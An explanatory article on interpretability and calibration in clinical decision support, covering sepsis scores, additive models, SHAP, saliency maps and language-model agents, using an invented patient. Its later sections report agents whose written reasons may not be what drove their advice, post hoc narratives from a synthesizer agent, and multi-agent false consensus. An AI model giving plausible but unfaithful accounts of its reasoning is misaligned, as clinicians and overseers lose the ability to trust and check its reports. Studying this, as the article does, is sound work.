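# Interpretability and calibration of AI systems in clinical decision support

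## Clinical decision support, from risk scores to agents

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Examples include a warning that two drugs interact, a percentage risk of stroke and a draft treatment plan. According to *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026), experts wrote the rules for the earliest systems by hand. The next systems used statistical and machine-learning models to estimate risk from the data of past patients. More recently, developers have built agents, programs in which a language model works through a clinical task in several steps and looks up information as it goes.

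Accuracy is the usual measure of progress in this field, but clinicians who use a system's advice also need interpretability and calibration. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can correctly understand how a system reached its output. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated system, about 20% of the patients assigned a 20% risk have the outcome. A more accurate system can be less interpretable or less well calibrated than the one it replaces.

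Sepsis illustrates the differences well. It is a syndrome in which the body's response to an infection becomes dangerous in itself. Watson, Updike and colleagues (2026), in *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*, cite an estimate of 48.9 million cases and 11.0 million deaths worldwide in 2017. The early signs overlap with those of other illnesses, and doctors must often choose a treatment before any test confirms the diagnosis. Mrs Hall, an invented patient, is 74 and arrives at an emergency department with a cough and two days of fever.

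### A score from a few measurements

The triage nurse computes NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, which hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse. According to the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), it uses six measurements that staff already record routinely, plus a supplement for patients on oxygen. Under the report's bands, Mrs Hall's 22 breaths a minute score two points. Her oxygen saturation of 95%, systolic blood pressure of 104, pulse of 108 and temperature of 38.4 °C score one point each. She is alert and breathes room air, which adds nothing, so her total is 6.

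NICE's *Suspected sepsis*, a guideline for the health service in England, bases its recommendations on the total score. A score of 5 or 6 usually means moderate risk. A clinician should review Mrs Hall within an hour and may delay broad-spectrum antibiotics for up to three hours while looking for a more specific diagnosis. At 7 points she would be at high risk, and antibiotics would be due within one hour.

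Anyone with the chart can redo this sum and see that a rate of 25 breaths a minute instead of 22 would have raised her score to 7. NEWS2 is about as interpretable as clinical software gets. It is also coarse, since it doesn't include her age or blood tests, and NICE tells clinicians to interpret the total in light of the patient's underlying physiology and other illnesses.

Turning six points into a probability requires counting what happened to earlier patients with the same total. *Comparison of qSOFA and SIRS for predicting adverse outcomes of patients* reports hospital mortality for each total on qSOFA, a cruder score that gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered consciousness. Mortality was 0%, 7%, 18% and 45% among patients with zero, one, two and three points. Mrs Hall would have one point, for her breathing, but it would be a mistake to tell her family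 that her risk of dying is 7%. The researchers calculated the scores in the eight hours before patients entered intensive care, and one point may carry a very different risk in a woman who has just arrived at the hospital.

### A model that returns a probability

Suppose Mrs Hall's doctor suspects a serious infection and orders a blood culture and the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a machine-learning test that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2024. The test requires twelve inputs, including vital signs, blood counts, creatinine (a marker of kidney function), and procalcitonin and C-reactive protein (markers of infection and inflammation). It can use ten more, including age and lactate. It outputs a probability of sepsis and one of four risk categories. Mrs Hall's probability is 40%.

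Nobody can redo that calculation at the bedside. The model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, and no single path through it explains the 40%. The results screen therefore shows which clinical and laboratory data contributed most to the prediction, as calculated by SHAP, a separate method that divides a prediction among its inputs. For Mrs Hall, it might list procalcitonin, creatinine and breathing rate. This is a post hoc explanation, which is produced after the output by a separate method or by the model itself.

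Models that give up a visible sum can have better discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Watson and colleagues computed the ImmunoScore retrospectively for 6,027 patients at seven US hospitals, all with a blood culture order, of whom 35.2% met the criteria for sepsis within 24 hours. The ImmunoScore had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.69 for NEWS, the general early-warning score.

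The difference is substantial but should be discounted somewhat. Several authors work for Prenosis, the company behind the test. Its developers also designed it to detect sepsis, whereas NEWS warns of deterioration from any cause. For admission to intensive care, which is closer to what NEWS is for, the gap narrows to 0.74 against 0.70. A better test also doesn't settle the treatment. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) state that sepsis is a clinical diagnosis and that no single biomarker or test should rule it in or out.

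### Right order, wrong risks

An AUC of 0.82 also does not show whether 40 in 100 patients given a 40% risk will have the predicted outcome. To see why, suppose two models estimate the risk of sepsis for 400 patients in four groups of 100, and no measurement can distinguish the patients within a group.

| Group of 100 patients | Patients who have sepsis | Risk according to model A | Risk according to model B |
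|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| Group 2 | 20 | 20% | 10% |
| Group 3 (Mrs Hall) | 40 | 40% | 20% |
| Group 4 | 60 | 60% | 30% |

Both models put the groups in the right order, and no model could rank these patients better. They have the same AUC, about 0.74, because the AUC depends only on the order. It is below 1 because even in group 4, 40 patients do not have sepsis. Model A is perfectly calibrated, but Model B gives each of the 400 patients half the true risk.

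Suppose the hospital adopts a rule that any patient with a risk of 30% or more gets antibiotics at once. With model A, the rule covers groups 3 and 4, which contain 100 of the 130 patients with sepsis. With model B, it covers only group 4, which contains 60 of them, and Mrs Hall has to wait for treatment. Someone who knew about the halving could double model B's figures, but a doctor who sees a single 20% on a screen cannot know to do so. Researchers are misled in a similar way. *Impact of different consensus definition criteria on sepsis diagnosis in a cohort* warns that, in studies of how to define sepsis, using the AUC to test whether predictions are correct can lead to false conclusions.

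### A workflow that searches, calculates and writes

Suppose instead that the doctor asks an agentic workflow whether Mrs Hall needs antibiotics now. In an agentic workflow, a language model plans steps, retrieves information, calls tools and uses the results before it answers or acts. The inputs are the question and whatever part of the record the software has permission to open. The agent reads the triage observations and the older notes. It finds a lactate of 2.6 mmol/L, which the laboratory reported after triage, and a 2019 letter about a severe penicillin allergy. It searches for guidelines and sends the vital signs to a NEWS2 calculator, which returns a score of 6. The output is a paragraph advising the doctor to manage her as high risk, take blood cultures, start antibiotics within the hour, avoid penicillins and X-ray the chest.

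Mrs Hall's lactate made the difference because NICE tells clinicians to manage a moderate-risk patient as high risk if there is evidence of poor blood supply to the tissues, such as a lactate above 2 mmol/L. The choice of guideline mattered too. SCCM recommends antimicrobials within one hour for "probable" sepsis, but for "possible" sepsis without shock it suggests a rapid investigation first, and treatment within three hours if the concern persists. It doesn't attach a percentage to either word. An agent that had retrieved only the SCCM page might have allowed two more hours before treatment and sounded just as confident.

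Researchers have built similar systems for a range of tasks. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) introduces SepsisAgent, which proposes doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure, simulates the patient's response, and then revises its prescription. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), an agent answered questions about years of records from patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. It came closer to the experts' consensus than simpler ways of feeding the records to a language model. Its error rate was within the range of the experts' own disagreements, but its errors had more serious clinical consequences on average.

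Such results provide little evidence yet about patients like Mrs Hall. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mapped 557 studies of medical agents and found that most of the evidence comes from public benchmarks, simulations, retrospective data and small expert evaluations. The studies assessed accuracy much more consistently than uncertainty, safety or whether a reader could trace the evidence.

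Tracing the evidence is harder than it looks because the reasons the agent gives may not be the ones that determined its advice. Its paragraph cites the lactate, the blood pressure and the guideline. But suppose the ambulance crew had written "?sepsis" at the top of their sheet, and that deleting this note would change the advice while deleting the lactate would not. The explanation would then be plausible but false. An explanation is called faithful if it gives the factors that actually determined the output. The list of factors on the ImmunoScore's screen carries the same risk of being unfaithful.

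Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* that the transcripts of current language-model agents show what the agents did, but their explanations may omit the findings behind a particular decision. Their agent, Decision2Care, writes no prose and returns a probability for every option at each step. On 546 past emergency admissions with one of twelve diseases (not including sepsis), it diagnosed 86.5% correctly, near the bottom of the 86.1% to 91.7% range of the language-model agents in the comparison. But it took about two seconds per case, while they took more than ninety, so the researchers could delete a result and run the case again. Removing lipase and amylase, two blood tests for pancreatitis, lowered its accuracy in pancreatitis admissions by 54 percentage points, while removing the imaging reports did not change it. Such experiments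 provide evidence about what drove the output that a well-written rationale alone does not.

### Advising and acting

So far, the agent has only advised on Mrs Hall's care. It opened a record, searched for guidelines and ran a calculator, none of which changed her care. If it had sent the antibiotic order to the pharmacy on its own, it would have acted. Dinc and Ardic treat the distinction between advising and acting as critical. They describe current applications as mostly preparatory, with agents gathering information and clinicians approving anything with a high impact.

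The label "agentic" is often a poor guide to how autonomous a clinical AI system is. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, interviewed 20 people in the United States between August and December 2025, including developers, physicians and researchers, and found no shared definition of the word. Developers used it to mean planning, memory and tool use, while people closer to the clinic meant automating a workflow with concrete steps. One professor of medicine called it "kind of a buzzword". One doctoral researcher in clinical AI put current systems at "0% autonomous", and the paper concludes that systems companies described as agentic operated "with sharply limited autonomy in practice".

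One assistant described in the interviews cut the time clinicians spent programming deep brain stimulators from fifteen minutes to five per patient, but clinicians still reviewed the settings before they took effect. Start-ups had concentrated on billing and insurers' prior authorization, where mistakes seldom endanger patients. The interviewees attributed these limits to liability and regulation as much as to the technology.

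Aránguiz Dias and colleagues go further and state that fully autonomous systems do not exist in clinical settings. Twenty interviews cannot support a claim that broad, particularly as the sample leaned towards technical people at universities and companies, and the researchers did not watch any system in use. The interviews are also almost a year old. The narrower finding, that marketing describes more autonomy than hospitals permit, is better supported because some of the people who reported it build these systems.

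When a hospital keeps a clinician in charge, that clinician is also responsible for the result. According to the same paper, a physician may bear responsibility under US malpractice law both for following harmful advice and for ignoring helpful advice. Mrs Hall's doctor therefore can't safely make a habit of either following or ignoring the software, and has to judge each recommendation on its merits.

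She needs to know why the system gives this advice. If the 40% depends largely on a raised creatinine, and she knows that Mrs Hall's kidneys have been poor for years, she has reason to discount it. She can only do this if the screen lists the creatinine and accurately shows its effect on the estimate. She also needs to know how likely the advice is to be right. The list of factors doesn't help with this, because it would look the same whether 40 in 100 such patients had sepsis or only 20.

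## Models that can be read directly, and explanations added afterwards

Developers have two ways to show Mrs Hall's doctor how much the creatinine matters. They can build a model simple enough for the doctor to read the effect of each measurement directly, or they can build whichever model predicts best and use a separate method to estimate what each measurement contributed. That estimate can be misleading even when the prediction is good.

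### Additive models

NEWS2 is an additive model: each measurement earns points, and the score is their sum. Generalized additive models keep the sum but replace the points with curves:

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

The odds of death are the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The intercept, β₀, sets the starting risk. Each function f is a curve that shows how much one variable, such as age, contributes at each of its values. Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

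*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes such a model, built from the records of 14,199 patients with pneumonia, about 11% of whom died. It has one term for each of 46 variables, plus ten terms for pairs of variables, such as age and cancer, whose effects on risk depend on each other. A patient with a risk of about 10% has log-odds of −2.2. To this, the model's curves add 0.35 for an age of 86 and about 1 for a temperature above 41.5 °C. If the other terms add nothing, the total is −0.85 and the risk is 1/(1 + e^0.85), or 30%. A doctor who thinks the thermometer was faulty can subtract the 1, which lowers the estimated risk to 14%.

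### The asthma case

The pneumonia records came from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method, which generated readable if-then rules, produced the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

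Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have denied them the care that made their risk low.

The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as deleting the variable, but they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody could see. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and therefore appear to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression because, although it had the same fault, they could correct it by changing one weight.

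Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern again in their additive model. They also found two patterns that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, probably for similar reasons. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 conference abstract on this work, explains that the rule-based system had produced no rule about chest pain or heart disease. The researchers believe the old neural network had learned those patterns too.

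An expert can repair an additive model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Setting it to zero assumes that asthma has no effect, although people with asthma have a much higher risk without hospital care. Redrawing it requires the expert to choose a number that can't be estimated from the data. The expert also has to notice the problem, which was easy for asthma because every doctor knows it is dangerous. Reviewers would probably have missed a false pattern that agreed with medical opinion.

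Larger models are also harder to read. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, of readmission within 30 days, from 3,956 variables. It had 4,456 terms, too many for a committee to inspect each graph for misleading patterns like the one for asthma. Software can still explain a single prediction exactly by sorting the terms by how much each adds for that patient. For one patient with a 93% risk, the largest contributions came from 40 previous inpatient visits, 19 of them in the last year.

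### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

The ImmunoScore's random forest has no curves to inspect, so its results screen uses SHAP. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They based it on Shapley values, which come from a 1950s rule for dividing a game's winnings among cooperating players. An input's share is the average change in the prediction when that input's value becomes known, across every order in which the inputs could become known.

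Suppose a model has only two inputs, procalcitonin and creatinine, and its average prediction is a 20% risk of sepsis. Given only Mrs Hall's procalcitonin, the estimate is 30%. Given only her creatinine, it is 24%, and given both it is 40%. The changes, in percentage points, are:

| Order | Procalcitonin adds | Creatinine adds |
|---|---|---|
| Procalcitonin first | 10 (from 20 to 30) | 10 (from 30 to 40) |
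| Creatinine first | 16 (from 24 to 40) | 4 (from 20 to 24) |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 13 | 7 |

The two shares add up to 20 points, the difference between Mrs Hall's 40% and the average. The ImmunoScore can use up to 22 inputs, which can be ordered in more than 10²¹ ways, so practical software uses methods that avoid going through every order.

Even in this small example, the shares are easy to misread. The model's estimate without the creatinine is 30%, but a doctor who wanted to discount the creatinine might subtract its 7 points and arrive at 33%. The figures differ because the two inputs reinforce each other, and the Shapley value gives each of them half of the joint effect.

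Correlated inputs cause a more serious problem. Most models can't run with a missing input, so the method has to fill the gap with values from other patients. It usually draws these either from all patients or only from those who resemble this patient on the inputs already known.

Suppose half of a hospital's past patients had both a raised procalcitonin and a raised C-reactive protein (CRP), and the other half had neither. One model uses procalcitonin alone and predicts 40% if it is raised and 10% if it is normal. Another starts at 10% and adds 15 points for each raised marker. Both give the same prediction for every past patient, and their average is 25%. For a patient with both markers raised, the 15 points above the average divide as follows:

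| Model | Source of the missing values | Procalcitonin's share | CRP's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procalcitonin only | All patients | 15 | 0 |
| Procalcitonin only | Similar patients | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Both markers | Either | 7.5 | 7.5 |

In the second row, CRP gets half the credit although the model never uses it, because a raised CRP indicates that procalcitonin is raised too. If Mrs Hall had rheumatoid arthritis, which can keep CRP high without any infection, her doctor might reasonably discount those 7.5 points. That would be a mistake, because the model did not use CRP to produce them. Drawing from all patients avoids this error but requires predictions for patients with one raised marker and one normal one, and no such patient ever existed. A flexible model's output for invented patients may be close to arbitrary.

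Correlated variables are still a problem for additive models. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a variable and refitting the model would change the curves of related variables. The curves describe exactly how the model calculates its prediction, but they don't show what causes pneumonia patients to die.

### Heat maps on images

For an X-ray, the inputs are pixels, and dividing a prediction among them usually produces a saliency map, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the image with the most influence on the output. The simplest version calculates, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel were slightly brighter. Other versions, such as Grad-CAM, use a coarser grid inside the neural network and produce smoother patches.

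If the software reports pneumonia on Mrs Hall's chest X-ray and the map is bright over her lower right lung, the doctor learns where the influential pixels are but not what about them mattered. The bright patch could reflect an infection, an old scar, the edge of the heart or a wire lying on her chest. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam make this objection in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They point out that clinicians have to guess which feature of the bright region the model used, and will tend to assume it was the one they would have looked for themselves.

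Some saliency maps barely depend on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image models with random numbers, which erased everything the models had learned. Several popular methods still produced much the same maps, apparently because they trace the edges in a picture regardless of how the model uses them. Maps from simple gradients and Grad-CAM did change. A map from a method that passes this test is still useful for catching gross errors. For example, a bright patch over a label in the corner of the film shows that something has gone wrong.

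### What readability costs in accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that hospitals seldom need to accept these problems. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she denies that accuracy and interpretability generally conflict when the data consist of meaningful variables, such as age and blood pressure. Many such problems have a large number of models that predict about equally well, and she thinks at least one is likely to be readable. She also objects in principle to post hoc explanations, because if a simpler account matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. The account must therefore misdescribe the model for some patients.

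The AUCs that Caruana and colleagues report support her on the first point:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs was the best of the five on pneumonia and practically level with boosted trees on readmission. However, the comparison includes no neural network, and its pneumonia data are not those on which neural networks led logistic regression by 0.09 in the 1990s. On the data in the table, neural networks had led by only about 0.02. The paper therefore shows that additive models can close a small gap, but leaves open whether they could have closed the larger one.

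A fair comparison between a readable model and a less readable one gives both the same inputs. The comparison of the ImmunoScore with NEWS didn't, because the ImmunoScore used blood tests that NEWS lacks. Those tests probably explain part of the ImmunoScore's better performance, and an additive model with the same inputs might have achieved much of the same improvement over NEWS.

Readable models are harder to build for images and free text, where the meaning of each pixel or word depends on its context. A curve for creatinine makes sense because a creatinine of 200 means roughly the same thing in every patient, but the brightness of a single pixel means nothing until the software has identified whether it shows rib, lung or heart. Similarly, "evidence of pneumonia" and "no evidence of pneumonia" differ by only one word. Neural networks do well on these inputs because they build their own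 intermediate variables, but nobody can read those variables. Rudin has some hope for readable models even here, and cites networks that classify a picture by comparing its parts with stored examples. But no readable model yet matches large neural networks across the range of clinical images and notes.

### Scores built by agents

Language-model agents may make readable models easier to build. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AgentScore, which writes checklists of at most six yes-or-no items worth one point each. A language model proposes rules, such as a blood urea nitrogen of at least 30. It receives variable names and summary statistics but no patient records. Ordinary software then tests each rule on patient data and rejects those that predict poorly on their own or largely duplicate an earlier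 rule. A second agent removes rules that make no clinical sense, and a third assembles the checklist. A nurse can use the finished checklist on paper, without a language model.

The checklists had a mean AUC of 0.71 across eight tasks from two American databases of hospital records, including predicting deaths from heart failure and long stays in intensive care. Logistic regression had 0.72 and a small decision tree had 0.73. When a language model wrote the checklist without its rules being tested on patient data, the mean fell to 0.59, so most of the performance came from testing the rules rather than from the model's medical knowledge.

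That is a small loss for something a clinician can memorise, but the comparison covers only readable models. The researchers included no large random forest or neural network, and they don't expect AgentScore to match such models consistently. The loss was also larger than average on some tasks. For acute kidney injury, the checklist had an AUC of 0.79 and the decision tree 0.85. A checklist trained on British patients with cystic fibrosis had an AUC of about 0.60 when tested on Canadian ones. That was better than the existing referral guidelines, but not far above chance.

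The paper's example score for deaths in heart failure shows why a readable score is useful. One of its six items gives a point for a creatinine between 1.5 and 5.0, so a patient whose creatinine rises from 4.9 to 5.1 loses a point as her kidneys get worse. There may be a reason in the data, such as dialysis for patients with the highest values, which would make this similar to the asthma rule. The agent responsible for clinical plausibility did not reject the item. A kidney specialist would spot the problem in seconds, and could then find out what happened to those patients before anyone used the score.

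AgentScore treats an item as unmet if its measurement is missing and can't be estimated reliably, which the researchers describe as conservative. But in a score that warns of danger, a patient can then look safer because nobody has done a blood test.

Agents can just as easily build models that nobody can read. *Human-Guided Agentic AI for Multimodal Clinical Prediction* (Pulavarthy, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in a competition to predict readmission within 30 days. An agent working alone built a single boosted-tree model that scored 0.846 in cross-validation on macro-F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Human analysts then told the agent to merge more tables, take 850 words and phrases from the discharge notes instead of 200 single words, and combine five models through a sixth. These changes raised the score to 0.896.

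The paper emphasises interpretability, and the analysts documented each of their decisions. That documentation explains how they built the system, but it doesn't allow a doctor to follow one patient's prediction through six models. The gain also probably didn't require so much complexity. Pulavarthy and colleagues credit human guidance with a total improvement of 0.065 across the competition's tasks, of which 0.041 came from extracting better information from notes, bills and vital signs. An additive model could have used much of that information too.

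### Whether validation can replace explanation

Some researchers think this search for reasons is a distraction. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors have never insisted on knowing why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and it is still uncertain how lithium works in bipolar disorder. Theories about mechanisms have often turned out to be wrong. He concludes that a system's tested accuracy and reliability matter more than an explanation of its reasoning.

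Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reach a similar conclusion because current explanation methods can't reliably justify a decision about one patient. They recommend thorough validation, which means testing the finished model on patients it hasn't seen. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that Ghassemi co-wrote, urges researchers to stop trying to win users' trust with post hoc explanations and to have experts check predictions against real outcomes instead.

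Clinicians seem to agree that testing matters. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues asked 18 of them whether they would trust an AI-generated scoring system, and the average answer was 2.72 out of 5. It rose to 4.39 if the system had been validated on 50,000 patients elsewhere. The sample is tiny and the question was hypothetical, but the increase is large.

The asthma case is a strong argument against relying on validation alone. In both the training and test data, patients with asthma had received intensive care and survived, so a model that predicted a low risk for them was correct. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that such patterns give a model high accuracy on the test set. He adds that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer, which only needs to predict who will die under the usual care. The model is dangerous only when used to change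 that care. Testing on more patients from more hospitals wouldn't have revealed the fault if those hospitals treated asthma in the same way.

London's comparison with drugs answers this only if software is tested as strictly as drugs are. Doctors can trust a drug they don't understand when trials have shown what happens to patients who take it. The equivalent for software is a trial of what happens to patients when clinicians follow its advice, and accuracy on old records is no substitute. A trial could have caught the asthma error, though possibly only after some patients had died at home, whereas reading the model revealed it without putting patients at risk.

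Another objection is that a validation study reports how a model performed across thousands of people, and the patient being treated may be unlike any of them. In a 2026 viewpoint, *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, Kelly accepts that explanations encourage clinicians to engage with a system and that validation should decide whether a hospital deploys it. But he argues that developers should go beyond average performance and show that the stated risks hold within subgroups, and that the system's uncertainty rises when a patient differs from those in its training data. Kelly offers this as a framework and doesn't test it on a working system.

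Even a system that met Kelly's standard would not have flagged the asthma patients. They were common in the training data and there were good grounds for a confident prediction, so a measure of unfamiliarity would have stayed low. Such a system would also not help when Mrs Hall's doctor knows something that is missing from the software's data, such as a history of kidney disease recorded at another hospital.

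Post hoc explanations also do little to show that a patient is unlike any in the training data. SHAP divides up the prediction for such a patient just as neatly as for a typical one. A readable model can do better if its designers display the data behind it. Caruana and colleagues recommend showing, beside each curve, how many patients had each value. In their pneumonia data, no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, because staff had entered normal rates as zero. Anyone who saw those counts would know not to trust the curve for a patient like Mrs Hall, with a pulse of 108.

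The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Afroogh and colleagues explicitly limit their criticism to models that are not readable from the start, and Rudin shares their distrust of explanations added afterwards. For a risk score based on vital signs and blood tests, a hospital can reasonably ask for both a validation study and a readable model. A vendor who offers only an opaque model should have to show how much accuracy a readable one loses on the same inputs. Readable models are mostly unavailable for X-rays and clinical notes, so the hospital has to rely much more on testing.

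## What an agent's record shows and what it leaves out

Agents that read clinical notes depend on large language models, so a doctor can't follow their calculations as she could follow an additive model's. But an agent also produces a trace, a record of its plan, searches, tool calls, tool outputs and written reasoning. Some of the trace is a log of events that a doctor can check, and the rest is the language model's own account of its reasoning. A trace can therefore run to many pages and look complete without fully explaining the advice.

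### The parts of a trace

In Mrs Hall's case, the trace might contain the following:

| Part of the trace | Entry for Mrs Hall | What her doctor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Read the record, find a guideline, calculate NEWS2, advise | Whether the later steps followed it |
| Retrieved sources | Triage observations, lactate of 2.6, ambulance sheet, 2019 allergy letter, NICE guideline | Whether each source exists and contains what the agent took from it |
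| Tool call | Vital signs sent to the NEWS2 calculator | Whether the numbers match the chart |
| Tool output | A score of 6 | Whether the sum is right |
| Messages between agents | None, because this agent works alone | In other systems, what each agent sent |
| Written reasoning | The raised lactate makes her high risk | Whether it is good medicine |
| Final advice | Antibiotics within the hour, no penicillins | Whether the sources support it |

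Ordinary software logs the agent's searches, tool calls and tool outputs as they happen, and a doctor can repeat any search or tool call. If the agent had copied Mrs Hall's breathing rate as 20 instead of 22, the calculator would have returned a score of 4, the correct total for the numbers it was given. Her doctor could find the mistake by comparing the tool call with the chart. She could also see which records the agent never opened. If the log contains no request for the list of current medicines, she knows to check that list herself.

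The agent's plan and written reasoning can't be checked against an independent record. A language model produces both as text, just as it produces the advice. The doctor can judge whether the reasoning is medically sound, but she can't tell from reading it whether it determined the advice. Dinc and Ardic recommend audit trails that document an agent's reasoning path, but these can store only the reasoning that the model wrote down.

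*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, distinguishes what happened during a run, what influenced the result, and what evidence supports it. The log shows that Mrs Hall's agent opened the ambulance sheet, but not whether the crew's "?sepsis" influenced the advice. The lactate supports the advice even if it did not influence the model. A doctor who checks every citation therefore learns whether the advice is justified, but not why the agent gave it.

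Agents can also complete their tasks by following instructions that have no clear basis. *EGSE* (2026) describes a medical agent that turns the dialogues of earlier cases into reusable workflows, each of which specifies when it applies, what to check and which tools to use. One version kept a record of the dialogues behind each workflow. In that version, 48 workflows passed an execution test, and a language model rated all of them as fully supported by the dialogues. Without the record, 39 workflows passed, but the language model rated only 13 of them as fully supported. It did not assess whether the instructions were clinically correct.

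### Calculated scores and estimated ones

Tool calls help most clearly when they replace a language model's guess with a calculation. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Interpreting Multivariate Physiological Time Series* (Gabrielli, Velardi and colleagues, 2026) describes Vivaldi, a system of agents that review an emergency patient's vital signs. A triage agent calculates standard measures, a doctor agent forms hypotheses and a consultant agent criticises them. A coder agent writes programs for further analyses, and a synthesizer agent writes the final explanation.

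The researchers compared Vivaldi with a single prompt that gave a language model the patient's data and asked for a full assessment. They tested five models and reported results separately for the two "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, and the other three. The F1 scores in the table are out of 100.

| Task and measure | Thinking models, single prompt | Thinking models, Vivaldi | Other models, single prompt | Other models, Vivaldi |
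|---|---|---|---|---|
| qSOFA (F1) | 63.6 | 100.0 | 48.1 | 100.0 |
| Mean arterial pressure (average error) | 11.8 | 0.0 | 9.7 | 0.0 |
| Triage level (F1) | 61.0 | 64.6 | 40.7 | 65.4 |
| Pain score (average error) | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Length of stay (average error) | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The perfect scores came from a few lines of fixed code, not from better reasoning. Mean arterial pressure is the diastolic pressure plus a third of the difference between systolic and diastolic pressure, and a program that applies this formula gets it right every time. A doctor can also rerun the program, so the code improved both accuracy and interpretability.

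A patient's pain and length of stay cannot be calculated from a formula, and adding agents produced more discussion of them but no new information. Estimates of length of stay got worse in models with and without extended thinking, and pain scores got worse in those without it. The assignment of triage levels, which depends partly on definite criteria, improved. Vivaldi recognised 30% of the patients in the most urgent category, while the single prompt recognised none.

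Six clinicians also rated the explanations, in 109 reviews. From the single prompt to Vivaldi, the average rating for relevance to the patient fell from 95.5 to 81.0 out of 100 for the thinking models and rose from 87.0 to 97.4 for the others. Each combination of model and method had only about eleven reviews, so these differences are uncertain.

Vivaldi's design gives a clearer reason to be cautious about its explanations. The synthesizer is instructed to keep the doctor agent's decisions and write a coherent narrative around them, so the final explanation is post hoc. A reader who wants to know how the system reached a decision has to read the doctor agent's earlier notes.

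### Agreement between agents

A log can also record exactly what one agent sent to another. Developers hope that agents with different roles will catch one another's mistakes, as a team of specialists might. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined six medical multi-agent systems in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, using an automated auditor to look for ten kinds of failure in 14,400 cases.

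In 98% of cases, agents repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence. In 29%, the final answer relied on an agent's assigned authority instead of its evidence. In 5%, an incorrect consensus suppressed a correct minority view. Unsupported observations appeared in 17% of cases and often persisted into later rounds. Collaboration didn't reliably improve accuracy, and many combinations did worse than a single strong model.

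In a validation sample, medical experts rejected 48 of the 200 failures the auditor had flagged, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower. But repetition was so common that a doctor shouldn't treat three agreeing agents as three independent opinions. The agents may all run on the same language model and may all have relied on the same mistaken reading of Mrs Hall's record.

### Testing whether the stated reasons matter

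Researchers test faithfulness by checking whether a model's answer and its explanation change together. They can remove a stated reason from the question and ask again; if the reason mattered, the answer should sometimes change. They can also insert a misleading hint and check whether the model follows it and whether its explanation mentions it.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set modeled on the US medical licensing exam. The study tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which have since had successors. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, with a quotation from the question for each step. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time, which changed the answer in only about 10% of cases.

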